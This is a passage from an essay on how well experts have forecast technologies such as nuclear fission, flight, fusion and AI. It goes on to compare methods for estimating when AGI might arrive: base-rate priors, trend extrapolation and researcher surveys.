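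Fermi's estimate also covered more than one step. To use invented figures, suppose he had thought there was a 60% chance that fission released neutrons promptly, a 40% chance that it released more than one on average, and a 40% chance that enough of them would hit uranium before something else absorbed them. Multiplying these gives 9.6%, though there is no record that Fermi reasoned this way. The last step was an obstacle in practice. Later in 1939, he and Szilard thought they had shown that uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake.

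So ten per cent looks too low for the neutrons alone but defensible for a working chain reaction. "Nuts" is harder to defend. The outcome can't settle the dispute, because events with a ten per cent chance do sometimes happen. The evidence for the exchange is also thin, since it comes from Szilard, who told the story after he had won the argument. But his alarm was recorded at the time, in a letter he wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss on 25 January 1939 about a "very sensational new development", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*.

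On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a uranium and graphite reactor that he and Szilard had designed. Less than four years earlier, he had called the possibility remote. He had also been slow to think about weapons. Byers (2002) reports in *Fermi and Szilard* that a colleague who visited him in the spring of 1941 found him uninterested in bombs and concerned only with whether a reactor would work.

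### Powered flight

Rutherford's remark was more careful than its reputation suggests, but a famous editorial on flight was not. On 7 October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River as soon as it left its launcher. Two days later the *New York Times* published "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", which estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a machine that really flew in "from one million to ten million years".

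The editorial based this figure on how long birds would have taken to evolve wings. This was a mistake, because engineers can change a wing in an afternoon and try again. Turing avoided the same mistake when he compared computers with pigs. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk on 17 December 1903, 69 days after the editorial appeared.

Wilbur Wright's opinion is much better evidence about experts than a newspaper's. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". In another account, he remembered saying that it would not happen in their lifetime. Either way, he was one of the two best-informed people in the world on the subject, and he was wrong by decades, since he flew within about two years. He told the Aéro-Club that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since.

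Wilbur Wright had reason to be gloomy in 1901, because the brothers' new glider had produced far less lift that summer than they had calculated from the published tables. They came to suspect the tables, built a small wind tunnel that autumn and tested some two hundred model wings. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902. Wilbur's forecast had assumed that progress would stay as slow as it looked just before they found out what was wrong.

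Wilbur recalled all this after his success had made him famous, when he had little reason to play down how hopeless things had once looked. But he was admitting a mistake of his own, and the failure of the 1901 glider is well documented.

### Technologies that came late

Fusion power, by contrast, has taken longer than predicted. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as happens in the sun, and people have wanted to generate electricity from it since the early 1950s. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

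Bhabha knew that fusion was possible, because the United States had set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. He also had a recent example of success, since fission had gone from discovery to a reactor in only four years. But a fission reactor runs at ordinary temperatures, whereas a fusion reactor has to hold a gas at tens of millions of degrees or more without letting it touch the walls. The gas kept escaping in ways that nobody had foreseen.

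In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had produced neutrons, apparently from fusion. Cockcroft, whose proton experiments had prompted Rutherford's remark and who now ran Britain's atomic research centre, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from the reaction they wanted. Within a few months his colleagues showed that they didn't. His error was the opposite of Fermi's, who had given only a 10% chance to something that turned out to be true. Both men were among the best-qualified people alive to make these estimates, but one estimate from each is far too little to show whether either was generally overconfident.

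American fusion planners were more careful in 1976. They published several timetables, each tied to a budget. With the largest budget, a demonstration power plant could be running by about 1990, and with the smallest, it might never run. Spending later fell below even the smallest budget, so the optimistic dates were never tested. Wernher von Braun's 1969 proposal to land people on Mars in 1982 was also never tested, because Congress did not fund it. A forecast that depends on money can fail even if the engineers judged the engineering correctly, but von Braun's date still misled anyone who wanted to know when people would reach Mars.

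In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules back from fusion. This was a milestone, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility as a whole still used more energy than it produced, which had been Rutherford's complaint. No fusion power station has yet supplied electricity to a grid, more than fifty years after the end of Bhabha's two-decade forecast.

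### Counting instead of collecting

A better method than trading more examples like these is to take a list of forecasts made before the results were known and count how many came true.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included home computers, pocket phones, months-long human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright found in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of those in computing and communications had, compared with a much smaller share in the other fields.

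If "very likely" means anything like 80%, Kahn and Wiener were about right on computers and badly overconfident on everything else. Albright attributed their success with computers to years of steadily falling computing costs, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. They had no such trend for hibernation. The presence of a trend seems a better guide to a forecast's accuracy than the forecaster's eminence, since the same two people made all the forecasts.

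The count is less reliable than it looks because many of the forecasts were vague. For example, judges might disagree about whether dishwashers are enough to fulfill the forecast of "automated or more mechanized housekeeping" or whether it requires a robot.

Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), a study for the US Department of Defense, used a much larger and more varied sample. Her team gathered forecasts from published documents, kept those specific enough to check, and looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. They also recorded each forecast's subject, method and time horizon. Forecasts for a few years ahead were more accurate than those for more than a decade ahead, and quantitative methods were more accurate than expert opinion.

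People can fit a curve only where there is something to measure, and technologies that can be measured this way may be easier to predict by any method, so it doesn't follow that everyone should use quantitative methods. Someone who had fitted a curve to the energy released by atom-splitting experiments up to 1938 would not have predicted fission from it.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, doubted that such studies could answer the question. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for evidence on how accurate people have been when forecasting ten or more years ahead, and found that he could learn little from it. Many old forecasts are too imprecise to score, and the facts needed to score others are hard to find. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check whether the things they called 70% likely happened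 70% of the time. They also often had little incentive to be accurate.

He also noted that there is usually no baseline to compare hit rates with. A forecaster who predicts every year that computers will get cheaper will have an excellent hit rate but deserve no credit for it, while one who is right about one wild idea in five may be remarkably good. We therefore can't decide which forecaster to consult from their hit rates alone, even if one is right 80% of the time and the other 20%.

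Muehlhauser concluded that nobody had kept the kind of records that would show whether long-range forecasting is possible. That seems right, and the lack of records is as much a problem for people who say that experts are hopeless at this as for people who trust them.

### Why wrong "nevers" are so famous

Books on innovation often cite Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and the *New York Times* editorial together. These examples were chosen because the predictions failed, so they are poor evidence that when an expert says something can't be done, somebody is about to do it.

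Suppose inventors propose 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 eventually work and 900 never do. Experts dismiss 720 of the failures and 30 of the successes, so 96% of their 750 dismissals are correct. But books of quotations collect the 30 mistakes and leave out the 720 correct dismissals, and a reader who has seen only those books will think the experts were always wrong.

The reader has confused two proportions. The share of successful technologies that some expert dismissed may be high, because almost every large invention had a prominent doubter. But someone who hears a new dismissal needs to know the share of dismissed technologies that succeeded, which is 4% in the example.

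Timing makes the distortion worse. A prediction that a technology will never arrive can be proved wrong on a particular day, as when the first aeroplane flew, but no day proves it right, because the technology might still arrive later. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists disbelieved them, and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. The sceptics appear to have been right, but hardly anyone quotes them.

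Wrong predictions of "soon" are also remembered less than they should be. Bhabha's two decades ran out in 1975 with no event to mark it, and by then other people had offered new dates. Fusion is an exception because its predictions have failed for so long that they have become a standing joke. But it is also a selected example, so it would be a mistake to treat every slow technology like fusion.

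A review like Albright's can score only the predictions people made, so it counts false alarms but leaves out discoveries nobody predicted. Nobody in 1937 expected the discovery of fission, for example, so a list of expected discoveries from that year would not have included it. A hit rate below one half suggests that forecasters promise too much, but they may also be missing the most important developments about to happen.

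### How to use an expert's date

The evidence supports distrusting any confident date, whether early or late, but not replacing it with the opposite prediction. If a leading engineer says that a technology is fifty years off, the history of flight is a reason to give some probability to its arriving in five years, and the history of fusion is a reason to give some to its taking a hundred.

An expert's reasons are often more useful than the predicted date. Rutherford's argument was sound for proton beams but had little bearing on neutrons, so a careful listener in 1933 could have asked whether there was another way to split a nucleus. A forecast that rests on an objection to one method can fail as soon as someone finds another. An objection based on a well-tested law of physics, such as the one against faster-than-light travel, applies to every method and deserves far more trust.

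It also helps to ask what an expert would expect to see before the technology arrives. Landau could say in 1934 that everything depended on finding a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, and five years later a few physicists with a borrowed $2,000 could check. Bhabha had no comparably simple test for fusion. For most of the history of forecasting machine intelligence, forecasters did not agree on what such a test would be.

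## How have forecasts of machine intelligence fared?

People who doubt today's AI forecasts often point out that researchers have promised human-level machines before. They most often quote Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the field. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many old AI forecasts, dates the sentence to 1960, so its deadline was 1980 rather than 1985.

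Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This defence seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines are able to do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still spend the day operating and leave him the typing. Simon distinguished what machines could do technologically from what would be economical, and his twenty-year forecast was about the technology. In 1980 no machine could do the job of a secretary or a surgeon.

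Simon had already missed an earlier deadline. In a 1957 talk, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning world champion in a match.

I. J. Good hedged more. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser also found three other forecasts of his:

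| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, between about 1972 and 1989 | 1979 |
| 1962 | Machines taking over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not by 2000 | None given |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine, between 1984 and 2004 | 1994 |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his predicted date sixteen years later. In his favour, he gave ranges, and in 1959 he added that his range applied only if the machine came within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. A single miss on an event called more likely than not also doesn't prove bad judgment. But both ranges were too narrow, and the later one ended in 2004.

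### Were the optimists typical?

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser concludes that some of the earliest AI researchers thought a couple of decades of work might be enough, and that such hype was greatest from 1956 to 1973.

The most extreme prediction from those years is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon by itself for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

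Most early AI researchers published no dates for machine intelligence. Muehlhauser suggests that those who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected slow progress and did write about it. In 1961 he said that computers handled long calculations easily but were poor at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He thought these might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components did a job together and no single component had a simple function. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Modern neural networks fit his description of a different kind of computer fairly well, although they run on ordinary digital hardware.

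The optimists did not convince every outsider. At the 1961 meeting where Shannon spoke, Minsky was willing to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. When asked how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Almost three-quarters expected a longer wait than Simon had. The median answer was 50 years, which is longer than in most surveys since 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, though the form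 apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years. The median implied a date of 2022, which was too early by most definitions, but by much less than 1980. Some early projects had already disappointed people by 1972, so researchers may have been more hopeful in 1960.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon, so it is also misleading to say that AI researchers have made the same promise in every generation. Another boom in the early 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In 1984, near the height of that boom, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". A later search of the literature found only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David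 Waltz. The history therefore contains only one clear episode in which prominent researchers badly overestimated progress towards general intelligence, which is too little to establish much of a pattern.

### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. It drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. "Between 2020 and 2060" would become 2040, which loses the forecaster's uncertainty.

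Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen had already failed, and Armstrong and Sotala thought these looked much like the rest. One cynical explanation they mention for the popularity of the 16-to-25-year range is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important without being proved wrong before retirement. They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

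The cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead is weaker evidence for the joke than it looks. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the cluster may mean only that many people around 2010 expected AI around 2030. Those forecasts have not failed, since a prediction made in 2010 for 16 to 25 years ahead expires between 2026 and 2035. They also resemble failed predictions partly because only fairly short forecasts could have failed by 2012. For example, a 1960 forecast that AI would take a century can't yet be proved wrong.

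Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. It was the result of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. The two authors had apparently used a column about how each person had reached the prediction, in which one of the options was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Good was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

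| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction, also removed duplicates and summaries of surveys from the collection, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap may be partly because people who expect AGI to take a century are unlikely to spend their careers trying to build it. People who volunteer a date in public also seem to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

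The six predictions from before 1980 all gave timelines shorter than the median of 30 years. The odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 64, so these forecasters probably were unusually optimistic. But these six had chosen to publish a date, and the 1972 survey covered more than ten times as many people.

### Forecasts that were too slow

More recently, forecasters have made the opposite mistake. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Several concerned *benchmarks*, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The institute's summary, *What did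 forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
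| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models could raise all the scores at once. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake, about how fast the models would improve, rather than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

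They were not pessimistic about technology in general. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

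Some short-range forecasts have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 2025 results with survey forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best systems reached 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Levermore (2023) checked AI experts' 2016 predictions and judged that progress had been faster than they expected in writing text and code, but slower in robotics and playing games.

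### A scenario that was too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI systems fully automate programming and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%.

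The 65% is an average of very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, whereas a company in the scenario reached that value in June. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

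The grade also depends on which figures the authors compared. One measure was the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the authors' actual model. They also gave themselves a low mark for predicting how much AI would speed up AI research, largely because they now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of them said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

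Self-graded forecasts call for some caution, but these authors published their individual results, including the unflattering ones. Their verdict that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace deserves less weight because, as they admit, some of those predictions were already true when the scenario came out.

One can use the 65% to adjust the scenario's dates. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32 months, so the automation of programming moves to late 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then moved this period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. Even at two-thirds speed, the scenario is very fast. But the adjustment assumes the scenario is right about everything that still has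 to happen, and the results for 2025 tested only its beginning.

### Why benchmarks don't give a date

Many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s used chess as their benchmark because they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would also have understood the core of human intelligence. On that theory, someone in 1957 who knew for certain that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997 should have expected human-level AI at about the same time. But the machine that won couldn't hold a conversation or recognise a face. Even a correct prediction of the chess victory would have led to a bad forecast of AI, because nobody knew how many other abilities were still missing. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy".

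Nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about every benchmark score up to 2028, but Ana thinks AI will then need three more abilities to count as AGI and Ben thinks it will need fifteen. If each ability takes two years and they come one at a time, Ana expects AGI in 2034 and Ben expects it in 2058. No score up to 2028 can settle their disagreement. The abilities also may not come one at a time. Language models learned to translate and to write programs from the same kind of training, and if the missing abilities come together like that, Ben's fifteen might take no longer than Ana's three.

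Benchmarks also favour abilities that are easy to test, such as solving mathematics problems. It is much harder to score how well an AI runs a project for a year, or whether it notices that its manager has asked for the wrong thing. Such work may require new methods, or AI may learn to do it as existing methods improve.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between *grind* and *insight*. Studios can predict roughly when they will finish a video game, because most of the work is of a familiar kind. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because the proof depends on an idea nobody has had yet. A benchmark score that rises steadily as companies spend more looks like grind, and extending the trend may work well. If AGI also needs an insight, as nuclear power needed the discovery of fission, extending the trend can't predict when someone will have it. Armstrong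 and Sotala complained that people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power often didn't argue that grind would be enough.

Even an elaborate model can fail because of one bad input. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. The writer Scott Alexander later reviewed her forecast, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at 30% a year, but only about two at 200%. Even with the right figure, she would have had to guess how much computation was enough.

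In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters did not share a long-range view, so their short-range success doesn't help us choose one. A more relevant test will come in 2030, when the institute can score a question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

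A forecaster can still learn from benchmark results how fast AI is improving. Suppose her 80% interval for AGI runs from 5 to 60 years away, and she learns that progress is twice as fast as she had assumed. If she changes nothing else, her interval becomes 2.5 to 30 years. She now has more reason to prepare for an early arrival. But the late end of her range is still twelve times as far away as the early end, because she has learned nothing about how much remains to be done.

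## How should belief be spread over possible dates?

Someone who has no idea how much work remains before AGI can still make a forecast. The crudest method uses only the length of time people have tried and failed to build it.

### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* adds two imaginary observations to the real ones, one success and one failure, and then takes the share of successes. Without the imaginary observations, the estimate would be 100% after only three sunrises. It would also be 0% for anything that has never happened, which would have ruled out every invention in history.

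After n years without AGI, there is one (imaginary) success in n + 2 observations. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2), and the chance of failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If next year fails too, the chance that the year after it also fails is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiply m of these fractions together and almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance of m more failures. The chance of success within m years is the remainder:

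m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 years without AGI by the end of 2025, so the chance of getting it in the following ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts:

| Start of the count | Years of failure by the end of 2025 | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
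| 1800, during the industrial revolution | 226 | 4% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000, roughly when computing power to match a brain became affordable | 26 | 27% |

The middle figure barely changes if trials are counted in months instead of years (120/961, or 12.5%). It rises a great deal if trials are measured by the amount of research instead of time, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If they do as much research in the next ten years as everyone did in the previous seventy, there will be as many new trials as old ones, and the rule gives almost exactly 50%.

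The rule also gives implausibly high probabilities at the beginning. Applied at Dartmouth, when n was 0, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first year and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving within ten. Even Herbert Simon's optimistic forecast allowed twenty years. With months as the unit instead of years, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

### Davidson's refinement

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), kept Laplace's approach but changed its starting assumption. (A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the detailed evidence.) Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only an annual note on how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and whether anyone had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive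 task as well as any human, for no more money.

The most important number in his method is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Laplace in effect sets it at 1/2. Davidson favoured a figure between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success within m years, after n years of failure, becomes:

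m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's formula again. Davidson counted 64 years of failure and asked how likely AGI was in the 16 years to the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or about 20%. With N at 300, the chance falls to 16/379, or about 4%.

This formula keeps Laplace's single imaginary success. Using more imaginary successes makes the estimate change more slowly. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with an initial chance of 1/100. After a hundred failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one imaginary success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

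Choosing 1/300 means judging, as of 1956, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years. Davidson based this figure on comparisons with other projects. For example, he listed eleven ambitious goals that scientists had pursued and found a median completion time of 75 years. He also looked at technologies that had transformed work and at famous mathematical conjectures. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

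When he instead counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, the chance was 15%. Research and computing power were both growing fast, so the coming years would contain many trials. He combined the three counts, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

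On Davidson's central assumption, seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the failure is weaker evidence against AGI coming soon than people often think. Anyone who thinks AGI in the next decade is extremely unlikely therefore needs some further reason, such as a belief that the problem always looked likely to take thousands of years.

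Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. In late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. A person isolated from that evidence would not know that AI writes most of the code at some leading laboratories, and would surely raise the estimate on finding out.

### Extending a trend

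Most people turn evidence of progress into a date by extending a trend. To do this, they need to know how fast the trend will continue and what level counts as superintelligence.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Suppose the limit today is 16 hours. The table shows how long AI would take to reach three possible finish lines.

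| Finish line | Doublings needed | Wait if the limit doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work (160 hours) | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 7.0 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 12.3 years |

A career is 500 times as long as a month, but at the faster rate, choosing a career rather than a month as the finish line delays arrival by only three years. Slowing the doubling to once a year adds another eight years. People who trust the trend can therefore disagree greatly about the finish line and still agree that AI will reach it soon.

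They could all be wrong if machines can reach the milestone and still lack other abilities, as happened with chess. MIRI makes a similar complaint about *scaling laws*, formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. The curves are real measurements, but they track quantities that don't reveal what a system will be able to do. MIRI considers estimates of how much computing power equals human intelligence almost purely speculative, and plotting one on the same graph as the curve makes the two look equally solid.

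In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. METR's trend, if it continues, reaches human level near the early end of this range, and his later dates come mainly from ways the trend could fail. Improvement might get harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress. He also leaves some probability that he is fundamentally wrong.

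The trend could instead speed up if AI takes over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now completes research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Tentative extrapolations suggest it will carry out months-long projects by mid-2028. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code entering the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort per workday of human labour.

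These figures are a good reason to move some probability to earlier dates. But the companies are reporting on themselves, and a workday of AI effort may not achieve as much as a human's. The figures also measure how much of the work AI carries out, which is weak evidence of whether it can choose the right research. If choosing research is the slowest part, automating the rest will help less than the percentages suggest.

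### What the surveys found

Another way to get a date is to ask many researchers. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the third round, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For a separate question, which asked the same about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116.

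Occupations are made up of tasks, so the forecast date for machines doing every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. It was 69 years later, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have seen the two questions as less closely connected than they are. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting all occupations, they had to consider four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may make full automation seem more distant than thinking about "every task" does.

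The forecasts also depended on the form in which respondents gave them. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the others gave the chance for each of several dates. On the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined both wordings of the question into one forecast. For each year he took the median of the respondents' probabilities, whereas the original analysis took the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was better, and the choice can make a large difference when opinion is split. When asked about all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near 0% and many others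 near 100%, so a mean in the middle is far from almost everyone's answer.

Respondents still disagreed widely after Adamczewski combined the questions. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ranged from 1% to 60%. Readers of papers that cite the survey would rarely learn this. Of twenty citing works, he found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

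AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. The 50% date was now 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A journalist could therefore truthfully write that researchers expect full automation in 16 years or in 72. The 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, before the progress of 2025 and 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

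### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues for *broad timelines*, forecasts that give real probability both to arrival within a few years and to arrival many decades away. He thinks people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long.

Ord's first argument against narrow forecasts is that well-informed people from different fields have looked at the evidence for years and still give very different dates. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to be almost sure that people whose dates fall outside it are wrong. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because when you disagree with someone as well-informed as you are, the other person is right about half the time.

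Ord also points out that most of these people have broad forecasts themselves. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030. He gives a 28% chance that it will arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord also cites leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

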